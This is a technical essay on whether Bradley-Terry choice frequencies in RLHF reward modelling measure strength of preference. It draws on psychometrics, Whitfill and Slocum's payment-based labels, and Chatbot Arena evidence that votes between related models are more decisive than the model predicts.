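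Savage's example doesn't violate strong transitivity, which sets only a minimum choice frequency. But it would if the boy chose the pony over each bicycle only slightly more than half the time. Because he nearly always chooses the better bicycle over the ordinary one, strong transitivity requires him to choose the pony over the ordinary one at least as often. Responses can be related in the same way, with an essay and a copy with one mistake corrected as the two bicycles, and an essay that takes a completely different approach as the pony.

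Shah and colleagues quote a 1997 study by Ballinger and Wilcox that rejected every specific curve it tested, although strong transitivity "usually survives scrutiny". Separate tests are needed to show whether votes on chatbot responses fit such curves any better.

### One judgement per pair

All these conditions concern choice frequencies, but a reward-modelling dataset contains hardly any. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) contrasts such datasets with Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous language models. At the time, the site had more than 1.7 million votes on 130 models, or over 26,000 per model. In a typical reward-modelling dataset, each response appears in a single comparison, so *N* responses have only *N*/2 comparisons. Estimating a separate score for each of *N* items requires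 at least on the order of *N* log *N* comparisons.

If each response appeared in only one comparison, fitting a separate score to each response would be useless. The Bradley-Terry loss for a pair keeps falling as the winner's reward rises relative to the loser's, so every winner would end up infinitely far above its loser. There would also be no comparisons connecting one pair to another.

A reward model avoids this by computing rewards from the text. Sports statisticians have long used a similar method to predict the strength of teams that have yet to play, based on features such as their players and funding. A reward model's features are an embedding, a long list of numbers that a language model produces to represent a prompt and a response. Texts with similar embeddings get similar rewards, so judgements of similar pairs can stand in for repeated judgements of one pair. If 1,000 annotators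 each compare a one-word answer with a fuller one, each for a different question about capital cities, and 730 prefer the fuller answer, the reward model can learn a difference of about one logit.

But similar pairs can have different choice frequencies. Suppose people would choose the fuller answer 96% of the time on half of these questions and 50% of the time on the other half. The correct differences are 3.2 logits and 0. A network that can't distinguish the two kinds of question fits the overall rate of 73% and gives every pair a difference of one logit.

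Sun and colleagues spell out what the usual interpretation of Bradley-Terry takes for granted here:

- Every response to a prompt has a true reward, which is a fixed number.
- Each annotator adds a personal bias to the true reward of each response and always picks the response with the higher total.
- Across annotators, the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, which is the same for all prompts and responses.

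On this account, all the randomness comes from which annotator gets the pair, and the same annotator would give the same answer if asked again. Real annotators do change their answers, as they did in the retests on kidney allocation and chatbot responses. But Sun and colleagues note that the same formula follows if the randomness occurs in each judgement instead, so these changes alone don't invalidate the model.

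The assumption that the biases have the same distribution everywhere is more demanding, because it gives all prompts a common unit. Suppose opinions about poems vary twice as widely as opinions about medical answers. When two medical answers truly differ by 2, 88% of people choose the better one. When two poems differ by the same amount, only 73% do, and the reward model learns a difference of 1. The developer would undervalue improvements to poems by half and couldn't detect the error from the pairwise data.

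### Does the learned reward converge?

Sun and colleagues prove that, under further conditions, a neural network trained with the Bradley-Terry loss recovers the true differences in reward as the number of comparisons grows. The true reward must be a smooth function of the embedding, the choice probabilities must not be too close to 0 or 1 too often, and training must come close to the best possible fit. The predicted choice probabilities then approach the true ones, so the predicted differences in reward also approach the true differences for most pairs.

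Smoothness, the assumption that responses with similar embeddings have similar values, could fail where it matters most. For example, two medical answers may have very similar embeddings but very different values if one recommends 5 milligrams of a drug and the other recommends 50.

The guaranteed rate is also extremely slow for embeddings of realistic size. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound on the error shrinks in proportion to

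$$
n^{-\frac{(1+\alpha)\beta}{(1+\alpha)\beta + d}}
$$

where *n* is the number of comparisons, β (here unrelated to the KL penalty) measures smoothness, α measures how rarely the probabilities are extreme, and *d* is the number of dimensions in the embedding. With β = 2, α = 1 and 2,000 dimensions, halving the bound would take roughly 10^150 times as much data. Reward models learn much faster than this in practice, presumably because the reward depends on far fewer features than the embedding contains. The theorem shows that the method is sound in principle, but it says very little about the accuracy of a model trained on 40,000 comparisons.

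Large distances are the hardest to learn. If the model predicts a choice probability of 50.1% when the true value is 50%, its reward difference is wrong by 0.004 logits, but if it predicts 99.9% when the true value is 99.8%, the difference is wrong by 0.69 logits. Sun and colleagues therefore advise comparing responses that are fairly close in reward.

### Is the right order enough?

After defending the Bradley-Terry model, Sun and colleagues argue that developers don't need it. They think a reward model is for identifying good responses, so it only has to rank responses in the same order as the true reward, a property they call order consistency. Any increasing function of the true reward has this property, even if its distances are wrong and the choice probabilities it implies are badly off.

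This allows a simpler method, in which the developer splits up the pairs and trains an ordinary classifier to predict, for each response on its own, whether it won or lost its comparison. The predicted log-odds of winning serve as the reward. Any off-the-shelf classifier works, including those based on decision trees.

Sun and colleagues also prove that if a model agrees closely enough with annotators' choices, it will mostly agree with the true order. The guarantee requires agreement on more than 85% of choices. No model can reach that level on new comparisons if annotators pick the worse response more than 15% of the time, so the theorem doesn't cover the noisier data that developers often have.

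Their experiments, which are more informative, covered more than 12,000 setups, combining six language models, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, three ways of sampling responses, six levels of annotator error, four dataset sizes, three kinds of reward model and five random seeds. Existing reward models simulated the annotators, with errors that followed the logistic formula. To evaluate each new reward model, the researchers had it pick the best of 500 responses, then scored its pick with the reward model that had simulated the annotator.

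The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry models at every dataset size. They were also more robust to annotator errors, which ranged from 5% to 38% of labels, although the Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. The classifiers' general advantage is striking because the Bradley-Terry formula described these annotators exactly.

But picking the best of 500 responses depends only on how they are ranked, so the experiments couldn't have detected a problem with the distances. Sun and colleagues chose this evaluation partly because training a separate policy for each of 12,000 setups would have been impractical. They also limit their claim about increasing functions to settings such as sampling-based optimisation and contextual bandits, where a system repeatedly picks one action to suit the current situation.

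Standard policy training also uses the distances between rewards, and a classifier can get these wrong even if it ranks the responses perfectly. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 0, 2.5 and 4, and each meets opponents with rewards of −4 and 4 equally often. They win 50%, 59% and 75% of their comparisons, so the classifier learns rewards of 0, 0.37 and 1.10.

| | True reward | Classifier's reward |
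|---|---|---|
| Always give the middle response | 2.5 | 0.37 |
| Give each of the others half the time | 2.0 | 0.55 |
| Response that best-of-*n* picks | The top one | The top one |

A developer can safely use either reward for best-of-*n*, but the classifier ranks policies differently when the goal is to maximise expected reward. The difference comes from the distances between its rewards, which depend on which other responses each response happened to be compared with. Order consistency is therefore enough for selecting responses and for training methods that convert rewards to ranks, but not for RLHF in its usual form.

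The two goals also call for different data. The order is easier to learn when annotators make fewer mistakes, but the Bradley-Terry model gets its distances from how often annotators make them. Sun and colleagues recommend asking annotators to compare responses to different prompts, because such responses tend to be further apart in quality, so annotators make fewer mistakes. In their experiments this produced better reward models, especially when the responses to each prompt were very similar. Simulated annotators can make these comparisons easily because they have a score for every response, but a person might struggle to say whether a birthday poem is better than an answer about a medicine.

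## Whether choice frequency measures strength of preference

Suppose annotators have judged every pair of responses thousands of times and a Bradley-Terry model fits their choices perfectly, so the log-odds add up exactly as the product rule requires. We then know how reliably people choose each response over the others. Policy training, however, treats the log-odds as strengths of preference, meaning how much better the person judging finds one response than another.

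### A spelling slip and a dangerous dose

Whitfill and Slocum describe two pairs of responses for which choice frequency does not reflect strength of preference. In one pair, the responses are identical except for an obvious spelling mistake in one. In the other, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong advice. Almost everyone picks the better response in both pairs, so the Bradley-Terry model treats the two improvements as almost equally large.

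Suppose three responses answer the same medical question. Response A recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, B recommends the right dose but misspells a word, and C recommends the right dose with no mistakes. If annotators choose B over A 99% of the time and C over B 99% of the time, treating choice frequency as strength of preference gives A, B and C rewards of 0, 4.6 and 9.2. A policy that always gives B has an expected reward of 4.6. A policy that gives C to 60% of users and A to the other 40% ranks higher, with an expected reward of 5.5, despite recommending a dangerous dose to those 40%.

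Mistakes unrelated to the responses, such as misclicks, limit how strong a preference choice frequencies can show. If annotators click the wrong button 1% of the time, the log-odds of choosing the better response can't exceed 4.6, however bad the worse one is. A clearer screen layout that cut misclicks to 0.1% would raise the limit to 6.9. If the dangerous dose is 100 times as bad as the misspelling, and annotators' errors in judging the responses have the same spread in both comparisons, the log-odds of choosing B over A should be 460 for the dose, compared with 4.6 for the misspelling. Annotators would then pick A over B about once in 10^200 judgements, which is far rarer than misclicks and too rare for any dataset to show.

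The spread of the errors may also differ between pairs. If *u* is the value of a response to the annotator and *s* is the spread of the errors when comparing *a* with *b*, then

$$
\log \frac{P(a, b)}{P(b, a)} = \frac{u(a) - u(b)}{s}
$$

We can estimate only the ratio of the difference in value to *s*, the spread of the error, from choice frequencies. Responses B and C differ in a single word, so anything that affects an annotator's opinion of one probably affects the other the same way, and most of the error cancels. This makes *s* so small that even a trivial difference in value makes the choice nearly certain. Savage's boy chooses between the two bicycles without hesitation for the same reason.

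If *s* is the same for every pair, the rewards have the right relative distances, and *s* is their unit. If annotators take more care and *s* halves, every reward difference doubles, even though nobody has changed their opinion of any response. This is harmless if it happens on every prompt, but not if only the annotators who judge code get more time.

### Annotators who never make mistakes

If *k* out of *n* judgements favour the better response, the reward gap that minimises the Bradley-Terry loss is log(*k*/(*n* − *k*)).

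| Judgements that favour the worse response | Fitted gap in logits |
|---|---|
| 27% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 2.2 |
| 1% | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 |
| None | No finite value |

With no errors, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, as it does when each response appears in only one comparison.

The relative sizes of the gaps disappear too. Suppose annotators always choose C over B, B over A and C over A. Rewards of 0, *t* and 2*t* for A, B and C bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero as *t* grows, but so do rewards of 0, *t* and 100*t*. Adding a penalty on the squared rewards keeps them finite. If the loss counts every pair equally, B's reward is then exactly halfway between A's and C's, because reversing the order of the responses and the signs of the rewards leaves the penalised loss unchanged. B gets this reward whether it contains a misspelling or a dose only slightly less dangerous than A's.

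In practice, the spacing between scores also depends on what the reward model has learned from other prompts and on when training stops. Better annotators have not made the spacing more reliable, because their choices give a more accurate order but less information about distances. This is consistent with Skalse and colleagues' result that noisy comparisons can reveal more than perfect ones.

### The Rasch paradox

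Psychometricians have argued about a very similar problem. The Rasch model, which Georg Rasch published in 1960, gives the probability that a person answers a test question correctly as σ(θ − δ), where θ is the person's ability and δ is the question's difficulty. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a person competing against a question. According to *Relationships between the Thurstone, Coombs, and Rasch approaches to item scaling*, Andrich showed in 1978 that the Rasch model is formally equivalent to Thurstone's model of paired comparisons with a logistic curve.

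The Bradley-Terry model also appears when we compare two questions. Suppose someone gets exactly one of questions *i* and *j* right. The odds that it was *i* are

$$
\frac{P(i \text{ right}, j \text{ wrong})}{P(j \text{ right}, i \text{ wrong})} = \frac{e^{\theta - \delta_i}}{e^{\theta - \delta_j}} = e^{\delta_j - \delta_i}
$$

The person's ability cancels, so if *i* is one logit easier than *j*, 73% of the people who get only one of them right will get *i* right, whatever their abilities.

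Suppose answers contain no random error, so everyone answers all the questions below their ability correctly and gets all the harder ones wrong. Psychologists call this pattern a Guttman scale. A correct answer shows only that the person's ability is at least as high as the question's difficulty, so the answers rank people and questions but don't show how far apart they are. *Measurement and Mind* explains that this seems paradoxical because we expect measurement to improve as error shrinks, yet removing all the error turns an interval scale into an ordinal one. It also cites a finding by Kubinger and Draxler that the usual way of fitting the Rasch model fails on error-free answers because there is no unique best estimate.

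In his 2004 rejoinder to Borsboom and Mellenbergh, Michell concludes that everything quantitative in the model comes from its assumption about errors. In his account, psychometricians get "what they want most (measures) from what they know least (the shape of 'error')". If ability is a quantity and the assumed shape is right, the errors reflect real distances. But the formula produces distances even if ability is only an order, and in that case they correspond to nothing.

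Klaas Sijtsma argued in 2012 that there is no paradox, and Stephen Humphry replied that it can occur if a measurement procedure is precise enough. Sijtsma and Emons (2013), in *Separating models, ideas, and data to avoid a paradox*, respond that the debate mixes up formal models, ideas about how people answer questions, and real data. We can make the same distinction for annotators. The Bradley-Terry formula is a model, and it is an idea about annotators that they err more often on close pairs. If a dataset contained no errors, we would have reason to doubt that idea, but the formula wouldn't contradict itself. Michell (2014), in *The Rasch paradox, conjoint measurement, and psychometrics*, maintains that the paradox is genuine. (Humphry had also proposed a different measurement model. *The emperor's new measurement model* (2011) objects that it can't be tested because the data don't determine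 its parameters, and that it has the same conceptual problems as the Rasch model.)

Noise can contain information about distances. A kitchen scale that displays only whole kilograms shows 1 for bags of 1.2 and 1.4 kilograms. If its readings jitter evenly by up to half a kilogram either way, it shows 2 for the lighter bag 20% of the time and for the heavier bag 40% of the time. Removing the jitter would make each reading more accurate but hide the difference between the bags. We can infer that difference from the frequencies only because weight is a quantity and we know how large the jitter is, both of which we could check with a better scale. Nobody has measured the spread of annotators' errors independently of the rewards, and Michell's doubt applies fully when a developer assumes that spread.

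### What a good fit can establish

Perline, Wright and Wainer argued in 1979 that the Rasch model is a form of conjoint measurement. Vessonen explains the connection in *The Complementarity of Psychometrics and the Representational Theory of Measurement*. The two attributes are people's abilities and questions' difficulties, which together determine the probability of a correct answer. Because the log-odds of a correct answer equal ability minus difficulty, the probabilities satisfy the cancellation axioms. For example, someone with an ability of 0 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty −1 and a 50% chance on one of difficulty 0, while someone with an ability of 1 has chances of 88% and 73%, so the same question is easier for both people. Vessonen concludes that a good fit is evidence that the axioms hold and that an interval scale is therefore justified, but not proof, since tests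 of fit have their own weaknesses.

The argument also applies to the Bradley-Terry model, with a response and its opponent as the two attributes. But the axioms here apply to an ordering of choice frequencies, whereas when annotators trade accuracy for politeness, they apply to an ordering of the responses by preference. Equal reward differences in a well-fitting Bradley-Terry model therefore mean equal effects on the odds of being chosen, and we would need a further argument to conclude that they are equal improvements.

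Psychometricians also disagree about whether probabilities can be the basis of a measurement scale. Andrew Kyngdon objected that the Rasch model doesn't map relations among real objects or events to numbers, as the representational view requires. Borsboom and Zand Scholten reply, in *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008), that fitting the model doesn't automatically produce a conjoint scale but could in principle. Whether it does depends on what counts as an empirical relation, which they consider an open philosophical question. Even if a developer accepted that annotators' tendencies to choose are as real as the lengths of rods, the resulting scale would measure only those tendencies.

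Borsboom and Mellenbergh instead regard a trait as something that exists before anyone measures it and helps to explain people's answers, so its distances don't come from error. On their view, a trait could be quantitative even if the answers didn't fit an additive formula. For example, one question might be harder than another for most people but easier for the most able. Similarly, strength of preference could have real distances even if choices violated the Bradley-Terry model. This removes one reason for scepticism, but a developer still wouldn't know whether the distances in a fitted reward are the right ones.

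A model can also pass a test of fit too easily. *Measurement and Mind* reports a simulation of 1,000 people answering 10 questions, which began with error-free answers and mixed in more and more random ones. A standard test rejected the Rasch model when up to about 35% of the data were random, but found no sign of misfit from about 65% upwards. The paper concludes that noise can make an ordinal attribute look as if it were on an interval scale. This warning is fair for the middle of the range, where the non-random answers still followed the Guttman pattern. At 100%, however, the model does fit, because it describes coin-tossing accurately if all abilities and difficulties are equal. The Bradley-Terry model would also fit annotators who chose at random, with the same reward for every response.

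Even a perfect fit is compatible with more than one set of distances. In *Measurement Scale in the Rasch Model*, van der Linden (1993) asks us to imagine a graph with ability along the bottom and a curve for each question showing the probability of a correct answer. If we stretch the ability scale in some places and squeeze it in others, the curves change shape, but everyone keeps the same probability of answering each question correctly, so the fit is still perfect. Van der Linden concludes that the scale is only ordinal.

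Similarly, if we cube every Bradley-Terry reward and take cube roots before subtracting in the formula, every predicted choice frequency stays the same. But the cubed rewards can rank policies differently, as the exponentials of attribute scores did. The usual objection to the cubed version is that its formula is more complicated. We can rule it out by requiring frequencies to depend only on differences in reward, but a simpler formula is a poor reason to prefer one policy to another.

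Gustav Fechner faced this problem in the 1850s, when he tried to measure sensation. He took the smallest difference that a person can notice as his unit and assumed that all such differences feel equally large. From this he derived the law that sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus. Johannes von Kries objected in 1882 that Fechner had assumed the units were equal without showing it. Reward modelling makes a closely related assumption when it treats two differences as equal in value because people get them wrong equally often.

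Choice frequencies need to be checked against another measure of preference strength, much as early thermometers needed to be checked against each other. According to *Measurement and Mind*, Herman Boerhaave owned two of Fahrenheit's thermometers, one filled with mercury and the other with alcohol. They agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water but gave different readings in between, because the liquids expand unevenly. Neither thermometer alone could show which of its degrees were equal, but comparing the two at least revealed a problem.

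### Asking what an improvement is worth

Economists often ask people how much they would pay for something. Whitfill and Slocum did this for more than 25,000 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They hired five labellers, some undergraduates and some freelancers with experience of judging language models. For each pair, a labeller picked the better response and stated the most they would be happy to spend to get it instead of the other. The labellers reported that giving an amount as well as a choice took about 6–10% longer than giving only a choice.

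The values look sensible. In one pair with a high value (6.34), the user asks about common data structures and the worse response is only a spreadsheet error message. In a pair with a low value (0.13), both responses explain what a nuclear family is, and the better one is just more formal and informative.

If *w* is the payment for going from response *y* to response *y*′, the training loss is

$$
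\mathcal{L} = \big(r(x, y') - r(x, y) - w\big)^2
$$

Using payments to measure strength of preference assumes that an additional dollar is worth the same to labellers however much they have already spent. The amount they would pay to get the better response then equals the difference in reward, in a unit that applies to every prompt. Whitfill and Slocum prove that, with enough accurate payments, maximising the learned reward selects the best available policy. Their impossibility theorem shows that choices alone can't guarantee this, even when they are error-free. Payments also work for consistent labellers, because someone who always rejects both the dangerous dose and the misspelling can still put a finite price on avoiding each.

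Whitfill and Slocum compare the payments with the Bradley-Terry model in two ways, and neither comparison is very convincing. They first argue that the payments are evidence against Bradley-Terry because their distribution has a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic distribution. But the model makes an assumption about the errors in judging a given pair. It doesn't require strengths of preference to follow a logistic distribution across pairs, and their distribution depends on which pairs the researchers include. Adding thousands of near-ties would have made the peak sharper without changing how people choose.

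Whitfill and Slocum also trained one model on payments and another on choices, using versions of DPO, and had both predict payments for new pairs. The payment model's mean squared error was 55.92% lower. They argue that the errors would have been similar if the payments had contained only noise, but a model trained to predict payments has an advantage even then. Suppose every improvement gets a payment of 1 or 3 at random. A model trained on payments learns to predict 2 every time, and its mean squared error is 1. A model trained on choices might predict 1 for half of the pairs and 3 for the rest. Its predictions have the same average and spread as the payments, but its error is 2. The first model's error is 50% lower, although the sizes of the payments contain no information about which pairs matter more. It would be fairer to convert the choice model's rewards into payments with a fitted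 curve before comparing the errors, or to check which model ranks the pairs by payment more accurately.

### Do payments lead to better policies?

The most direct test used two policies that differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could judge each policy as a whole. Labellers first gave their choices and payments for each prompt, then said which policy they preferred overall. Training could mix the two policies in any proportion, and Whitfill and Slocum checked whether it gave more weight to the preferred one. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on the full dataset with each method.

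| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Gives more weight to the preferred policy, 401 cases | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| Favours the better response in new pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, for substantive differences | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, for differences in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

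The methods disagreed in 48 of the 401 cases. Payments led to an acceptable policy in 44 of these and choices in 16. These add up to more than 48 because both policies count as acceptable when a labeller is indifferent. Without the 12 apparent ties, payments led to the acceptable policy in 32 cases and choices in 4.

This is good evidence that payments contain information that single choices don't. It is weaker evidence that payments match an independent preference between policies, because the same labellers provided both and may have added up their own payments to decide which policy they preferred. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded one after it gave promising results, which makes a lucky result more likely. Most importantly for the Bradley-Terry model, they compared payments with single choices, not with choice frequencies. With one choice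 per prompt, training can do little more than count which policy wins on more prompts. Researchers would need to collect many choices for each pair to find out whether frequencies would have done as well.

On the full dataset, both models favoured the better response in new pairs only slightly more often than chance. The payment model did better on pairs with high payments and on substantive differences, as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but worse on style. This fits the idea that payments direct training towards more important improvements. But the results varied a lot with β. At β = 0.01 the payment model favoured the better response 65% of the time and the choice model 50%, while at β = 0.25 both did so only 34% of the time. The difference on Arena-Hard is about ten extra wins over 500 prompts, and Whitfill and Slocum report no margin of error for it.

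A further experiment used a reward model in place of the labellers. One version of the training used the exact difference between the rewards for two responses, and the other used only which reward was higher. The version with the differences achieved a 50% higher average reward, and after 2,000 training steps it was already ahead of where the other was after more than 14,000. This shows how useful strengths of preference would be if we could observe them perfectly. But the comparison is unfair to Bradley-Terry, which infers the strength of a preference from how often labellers make errors, because the simulated choices contained none.

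### What the payments measure

Labellers did not have to pay the amounts they stated, though Whitfill and Slocum cite research which found that stated and real payments usually differ little. Exaggerating every payment by the same factor would do no harm, because only the unit would change, but exaggerating more for health questions, where a low price might look callous, would change the relative distances. Labellers also earned bonuses for agreeing with one another, which may have encouraged them to give the answers they expected from others.

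The question does not make entirely clear whose benefit the labeller should value. A healthy labeller who sees a stranger's query about insulin has no personal use for a correct answer. One labeller might state what the answer is worth to the stranger, while another might state what reading it would be worth to themselves.

Comparing labellers is harder still. Each training example comes from a single labeller, and in a small separate test the labellers agreed only about 67% of the time. Some valuations were in money, while others were relative to a reference improvement worth 1. Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeller's valuations by their standard deviation to put them on a common scale. They justify this with their theorem that multiplying the reward by a constant doesn't change the ranking of policies. But the theorem applies only if the constant is the same for all prompts, and they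 use a different one for each labeller.

Suppose one labeller judges only medical answers and values two improvements at $5 and $15, while another judges only poems and values two improvements at 5 and 15 cents. Dividing each labeller's payments by their spread makes the improvements to the poems count as much as those to the medical answers. The problem is smaller if every labeller sees a similar mix of prompts. Dividing by the spread then assumes only that all labellers care equally about the quality of responses overall, much as standardising ratings does. It also corrects for one labeller being richer than another, which is probably desirable. But it is impossible to tell from the payments alone whether a labeller who pays more is rich, generous or more concerned about the answers.

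### Response times and lotteries

Developers could also record how long each choice takes, since people tend to decide more slowly between options they find close. In the drift-diffusion model, a standard psychological account of quick decisions, a person accumulates impressions for one option or the other until they reach a threshold, at an average rate that depends on the difference in value. For pairs that are already easy, doubling the difference might raise the choice frequency only from 99% to 99.99%, but it would cut the average decision time roughly in half. Without any noise, choices would be perfectly consistent, but a larger difference would still lead to a faster decision. Response times could therefore help measure how far apart two options are in value when choice frequencies are at or near 100%.

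Like choice frequencies, response times mostly measure how easy it is to tell which response is better. People can reject an obvious misspelling as quickly as obviously dangerous advice, so response times wouldn't show that they care less about the misspelling. An annotator may also need several minutes to find a wrong dose in a long answer, and that delay would reflect how well hidden the error is.

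Choices between lotteries ask a different question. Take the three answers about the medicine again, and offer the annotator either B, which misspells a word, or a lottery that gives the perfect answer C with probability *p* and the dangerous answer A otherwise. If the annotator is indifferent, then

$$
u(B) = p\,u(C) + (1 - p)\,u(A)
$$

The Bradley-Terry rewards of 0 for the answer with a dangerous dose, 4.6 for the misspelled answer and 9.2 for the perfect answer imply that an annotator would be indifferent between the misspelled answer and a coin flip between the other two. Hardly anyone would take that risk just to avoid a misspelling. If an annotator accepts the gamble only when the chance of getting the perfect answer reaches 99.9%, then correcting the dose is worth 999 times as much to them as correcting the spelling.

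Annotators will make errors here too, but the unit of measurement doesn't depend on their errors. We would vary *p* to find the point at which an annotator picks the lottery half the time. A more careful annotator switches more sharply between the options, but at the same point, provided errors in either direction are equally likely. Better annotators therefore make the measurement more precise, and the Rasch paradox doesn't arise. The same is true if we offer people a choice between a better response and various sums of money.

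Lotteries also suit policy training, because a policy is itself a lottery over responses. If annotators dislike taking risks with medical answers, the rewards should reflect that. But people are not very good at judging small probabilities, and an annotator may not distinguish a 0.1% chance of a dangerous answer from a 0.01% chance, although the difference changes the relative value of the spelling correction tenfold. Lotteries over the answers to one question also can't provide a common unit for different prompts. For that, annotators would have to compare, say, a 1% lower chance of a dangerous medical answer with a certain improvement to a birthday poem. Whitfill and Slocum mention ratings based on lottery choices only as a possibility for future work.

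## Whether human votes satisfy the Bradley-Terry conditions

Checking whether choices satisfy the product rule behind the Bradley-Terry model requires many votes on the same pairs. Reward-modelling datasets rarely have them, but Chatbot Arena has thousands of votes on some pairs of whole language models.

### Votes between related models

In 1960 Debreu gave an example in which a rule like Bradley-Terry should fail. When people choose between two recordings of the same piece of music, they compare the few details that differ, so they pick the better one more often than its general appeal would suggest. When they choose between either recording and something quite different, their choice depends on taste.

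Language models come in near-copies too. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, looked for Debreu's effect in 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models from April 2023 to August 2024. They sorted the pairs of models by relation before using any votes. After they dropped ties and rarely compared pairs, 1.14 million votes on 2,650 pairs remained, including 17 pairs of versions of one model, 49 pairs of sizes from one generation and 119 other pairs from one lab. They gave each model *i* a score *s*₍i₎ and fitted

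$$
\log \frac{P(i, j)}{P(j, i)} = k\,(s_i - s_j)
$$

The multiplier *k* measures how decisive the votes are for a given difference in score. It is 1 for unrelated models, and the Bradley-Terry model requires it to be 1 for every pair.

| Relation | *k* in the 2024 data (95% interval) | *k* with ties included | *k* in newer data from 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 (1.20 to 1.76) | 1.21 | 1.24 |
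| Sizes of one generation | 1.26 (1.14 to 1.34) | 1.23 | 1.15 |
| Other models from one lab | 1.12 (1.01 to 1.19) | 1.13 | 1.17 |

A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate from 70% to 76%, or from 55% to 57%. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, although their results against the same other models imply only 60.3%.

The effect also appears without fitting *k*. For each pair, the researchers compared the log-odds from direct votes with the log-odds implied by separate votes on each model against shared opponents. The direct log-odds were 0.99 times the implied ones for unrelated models, but 1.28 times for two versions of a model, 1.23 times for two sizes of a model and 1.10 times for other models from the same lab.

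Timing doesn't seem to explain this. Arena shows new models especially often after launch, frequently against their predecessors, so votes between related models could come from different weeks than those models' other votes. But when each model had a separate score for each week, the multipliers were 1.36, 1.23 and 1.13. Unrelated models that launched within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99.

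The treatment of ties matters more. Voters called a tie in 44% of votes between versions of one model, compared with 35% between unrelated models. Including every tie lowers the multiplier for versions from 1.37 to 1.21, and counting each tie as half a win for both models, as Arena does, lowers the three multipliers to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. The 2025 data have only a thirteenth as many votes. Their three multipliers jointly differ significantly from 1 (p = 0.004), but individually they are too uncertain to establish much. The evidence that votes between related models are more decisive is good, but the figure of 1.37 is much less certain.

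### Why similarity makes votes more decisive

When voters compare near-copies, such as two responses that differ only in a misspelling, most of the error in their judgments cancels. For example, a dislike of bullet points won't affect a vote between two versions of a model that both use them, but it can decide a vote between one of those versions and a model that writes in paragraphs.

In Thurstone's theory, if ρ is the correlation between the errors for two related models, ρ₀ is the correlation for unrelated models, and all errors have the same spread, then

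$$
k = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho_0}{1 - \rho}}
$$

If unrelated models have uncorrelated errors, a multiplier of 1.37 corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.47, and a multiplier of 1.12 corresponds to 0.20. The better of two near-copies therefore wins more often than the better of two unrelated models with the same difference in value.

Bakshi and colleagues also measured how alike the models' answers were. In the 2025 data, similarity of wording predicted how decisive the votes were, and once it was accounted for, knowing which models were related added almost nothing to the prediction. In a smaller set of answers from 2024, similarity of formatting was the best predictor, and knowing which models were related still improved the prediction. In both datasets, similarity of wording or formatting predicted decisiveness better than similarity of meaning did. This fits the idea that shared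 stylistic quirks cancel out, though these are only correlations.

A theory of limited attention predicts the opposite, that people choose almost at random between near-copies because they struggle to tell them apart. Voters do call more ties between related models, but when they pick a winner, they agree on it more than the scores predict.

### Why the order survives

Multiplying a difference in score by a positive number never changes which model is ahead. It does change how far ahead that model appears to be. Suppose the new version of a model has a score of 0.5, while its old version and an unrelated model both have a score of 0. With a multiplier of 1.37 for versions, the model predicts these results:

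| Comparison | Log-odds | Win rate of the first |
|---|---|---|
| New version against the unrelated model | 0.50 | 62% |
| New version against the old version | 0.69 | 66% |
| Old version against the unrelated model | 0 | 50% |

The new version ranks first either way, so the votes still support an ordinal scale. But the old version and the unrelated model are tied, so under Bradley-Terry the new version should have the same log-odds of beating each. The observed log-odds differ, so no three scores can reproduce them exactly.

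Replacing the logistic curve with another wouldn't help, because these win rates violate strong stochastic transitivity. That condition would require the new version to beat the unrelated model at least 66% of the time. The old and new versions correspond to the two bicycles in Savage's example, and the unrelated model corresponds to the pony.

Correcting for family relations barely changed the Arena leaderboard. The rank correlation between the old and new scores was 0.9999, and no two related models swapped places. Scores moved by an average of 2.2 points on Arena's Elo scale, which changes the win rate between closely matched models by about 0.3 percentage points. About 89% of votes compare unrelated models, so these votes largely determine the scores.

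A lab that wants to know *how much* better its new version is than the old one should compare the two directly. In a simulation based on the fitted model, about 260 direct votes gave an estimate of the win rate with a typical error of 3 percentage points. With votes against other models, an error of about 2.5 points remained however many votes the lab collected.

Correcting the scores afterwards is less reliable. In held-out votes from 2024, the ordinary scores understated the log-odds between related models by about 9%, and the correction roughly halved this error. But most of the improvement in overall prediction came from predicting ties. When the researchers learned a correction from older data and applied it to newer models, the gain in predicting winners was too small to distinguish from zero.

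### From whole models to single responses

An Arena score describes a model's performance across many prompts and voters, whereas a reward model scores one response to one prompt. Pooling prompts could produce the Arena result even if the Bradley-Terry formula held exactly for every prompt.

Suppose a model is 1 logit better than its sibling on every prompt, so it wins 73% of the votes between them. It is also 1 logit better than an unrelated model on average, but 3 logits better on half the prompts and 1 logit worse on the other half. It beats the unrelated model 95% of the time on the first half and 27% on the second, or 61% overall. Votes between the siblings look more decisive because the siblings are strong and weak on the same prompts. Differences between voters could have a similar effect.

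To test this explanation, Bakshi and colleagues sorted the 2025 prompts into 20 topics and gave each model a separate score for each topic. If pooling topics caused the effect, the multipliers should have fallen towards 1, but they rose to 1.46 for versions, 1.20 for sizes and 1.24 for other models from one lab. This doesn't rule out the explanation, because two prompts on the same topic can still suit different models.

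Arena shows only two answers at a time, so it can't test Luce's choice axiom for larger sets. To test this, the researchers had four language models choose among three answers to each of 200 prompts. Some sets contained answers from two related models and one unrelated model. In others, an answer from a second unrelated model of similar strength replaced one of the related models' answers. Luce's axiom requires that this replacement not change the odds of choosing one of the two remaining answers over the other.

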